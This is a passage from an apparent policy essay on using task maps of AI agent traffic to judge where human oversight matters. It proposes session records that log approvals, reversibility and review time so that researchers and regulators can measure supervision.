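The best defence of task maps is that they show where autonomy matters, even if they can't measure it. The same degree of autonomy is more dangerous in some fields than in others. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but checking a legal argument or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it. A map that shows agents spreading from software into medicine or finance therefore gives a regulator good reason to ask how people supervise them there.

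Maps have already picked up changes of this sort. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of API traffic for automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled, as did the share for sales outreach. Neither finding required knowing who approved the trades, and both can help researchers decide whom to ask. The June report also treats task labels as a rough predictor of discretion, since translations tend to involve less of it than building websites in every Anthropic product.

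A task map ranks fields by volume, but the field with the most tool calls may not have the most risk from unsupervised actions. Suppose that out of 100,000 tool calls, 50,000 are in software and 2,000 are in finance, and that 0.1 percent of the software calls and 5 percent of the finance calls are both irreversible and unapproved. Software would then have 50 such actions and finance would have 100. The map shows how many calls are in each field, but the two rates have to come from oversight records.

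Anthropic's February study also applies privacy thresholds, which can hide rare uses completely. Domain shares are therefore a reasonable guide to where common uses are growing, but a poor guide to rare uses.

### One record for the task and the oversight

The studies so far record tasks and supervision in different places. Researchers could test the value of a task label directly if each session carried both:

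- the O*NET tasks involved, with more than one allowed, and the user's occupation if the company knows it
- whether a person, a schedule or another agent started the session
- for each action, whether the settings allowed it automatically or a person approved or refused it, and how long that person took
- whether anyone could reverse the action, and whether anyone did
- any review that took place after the agent finished.

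The time a user takes to approve output would help to expose rubber stamping. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Claude writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take a careful reader ten minutes at 240 words a minute. An approval after three seconds is therefore evidence only that the user clicked.

With such records from many firms, researchers could calculate how much of the variation in oversight the task label explains, compared with the user, the product and the company. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, the activity explained about 2 percent of the variation in how much autonomy developers said they gave agents. Records from a wider range of work might well give a higher figure. If the label explained most of the variation, including at firms outside the sample, researchers could use existing maps to estimate oversight where nobody has collected data on it.

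Task labels could differ in their average level of delegation without showing how much was delegated in a particular session. Suppose 40 percent of programming sessions and 20 percent of bookkeeping sessions ran with automatic approval. The label would then help to estimate the total number of automatically approved sessions, but the best guess for any single session would be "not automatic" under either label. A regulator could therefore use the map to make a national estimate, but it would not tell an auditor how one company's agent was used.

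Much of the data already exists. Anthropic has published approval rates for Claude Code in one study and kinds of work, inferred occupations and decision shares in another, so it could probably combine them without collecting more. OpenAI can group Codex turns into threads and knows many organisational users' job titles. Linking API requests is harder, because customers would have to attach a session identifier to them, and Anthropic has called for companies to develop privacy-preserving ways to link requests. For agents with public code, researchers could at least read the approval settings, as Cihon and colleagues did. All of these methods would miss reviews inside customers' own systems, so someone would have to ask the companies that carry them out.
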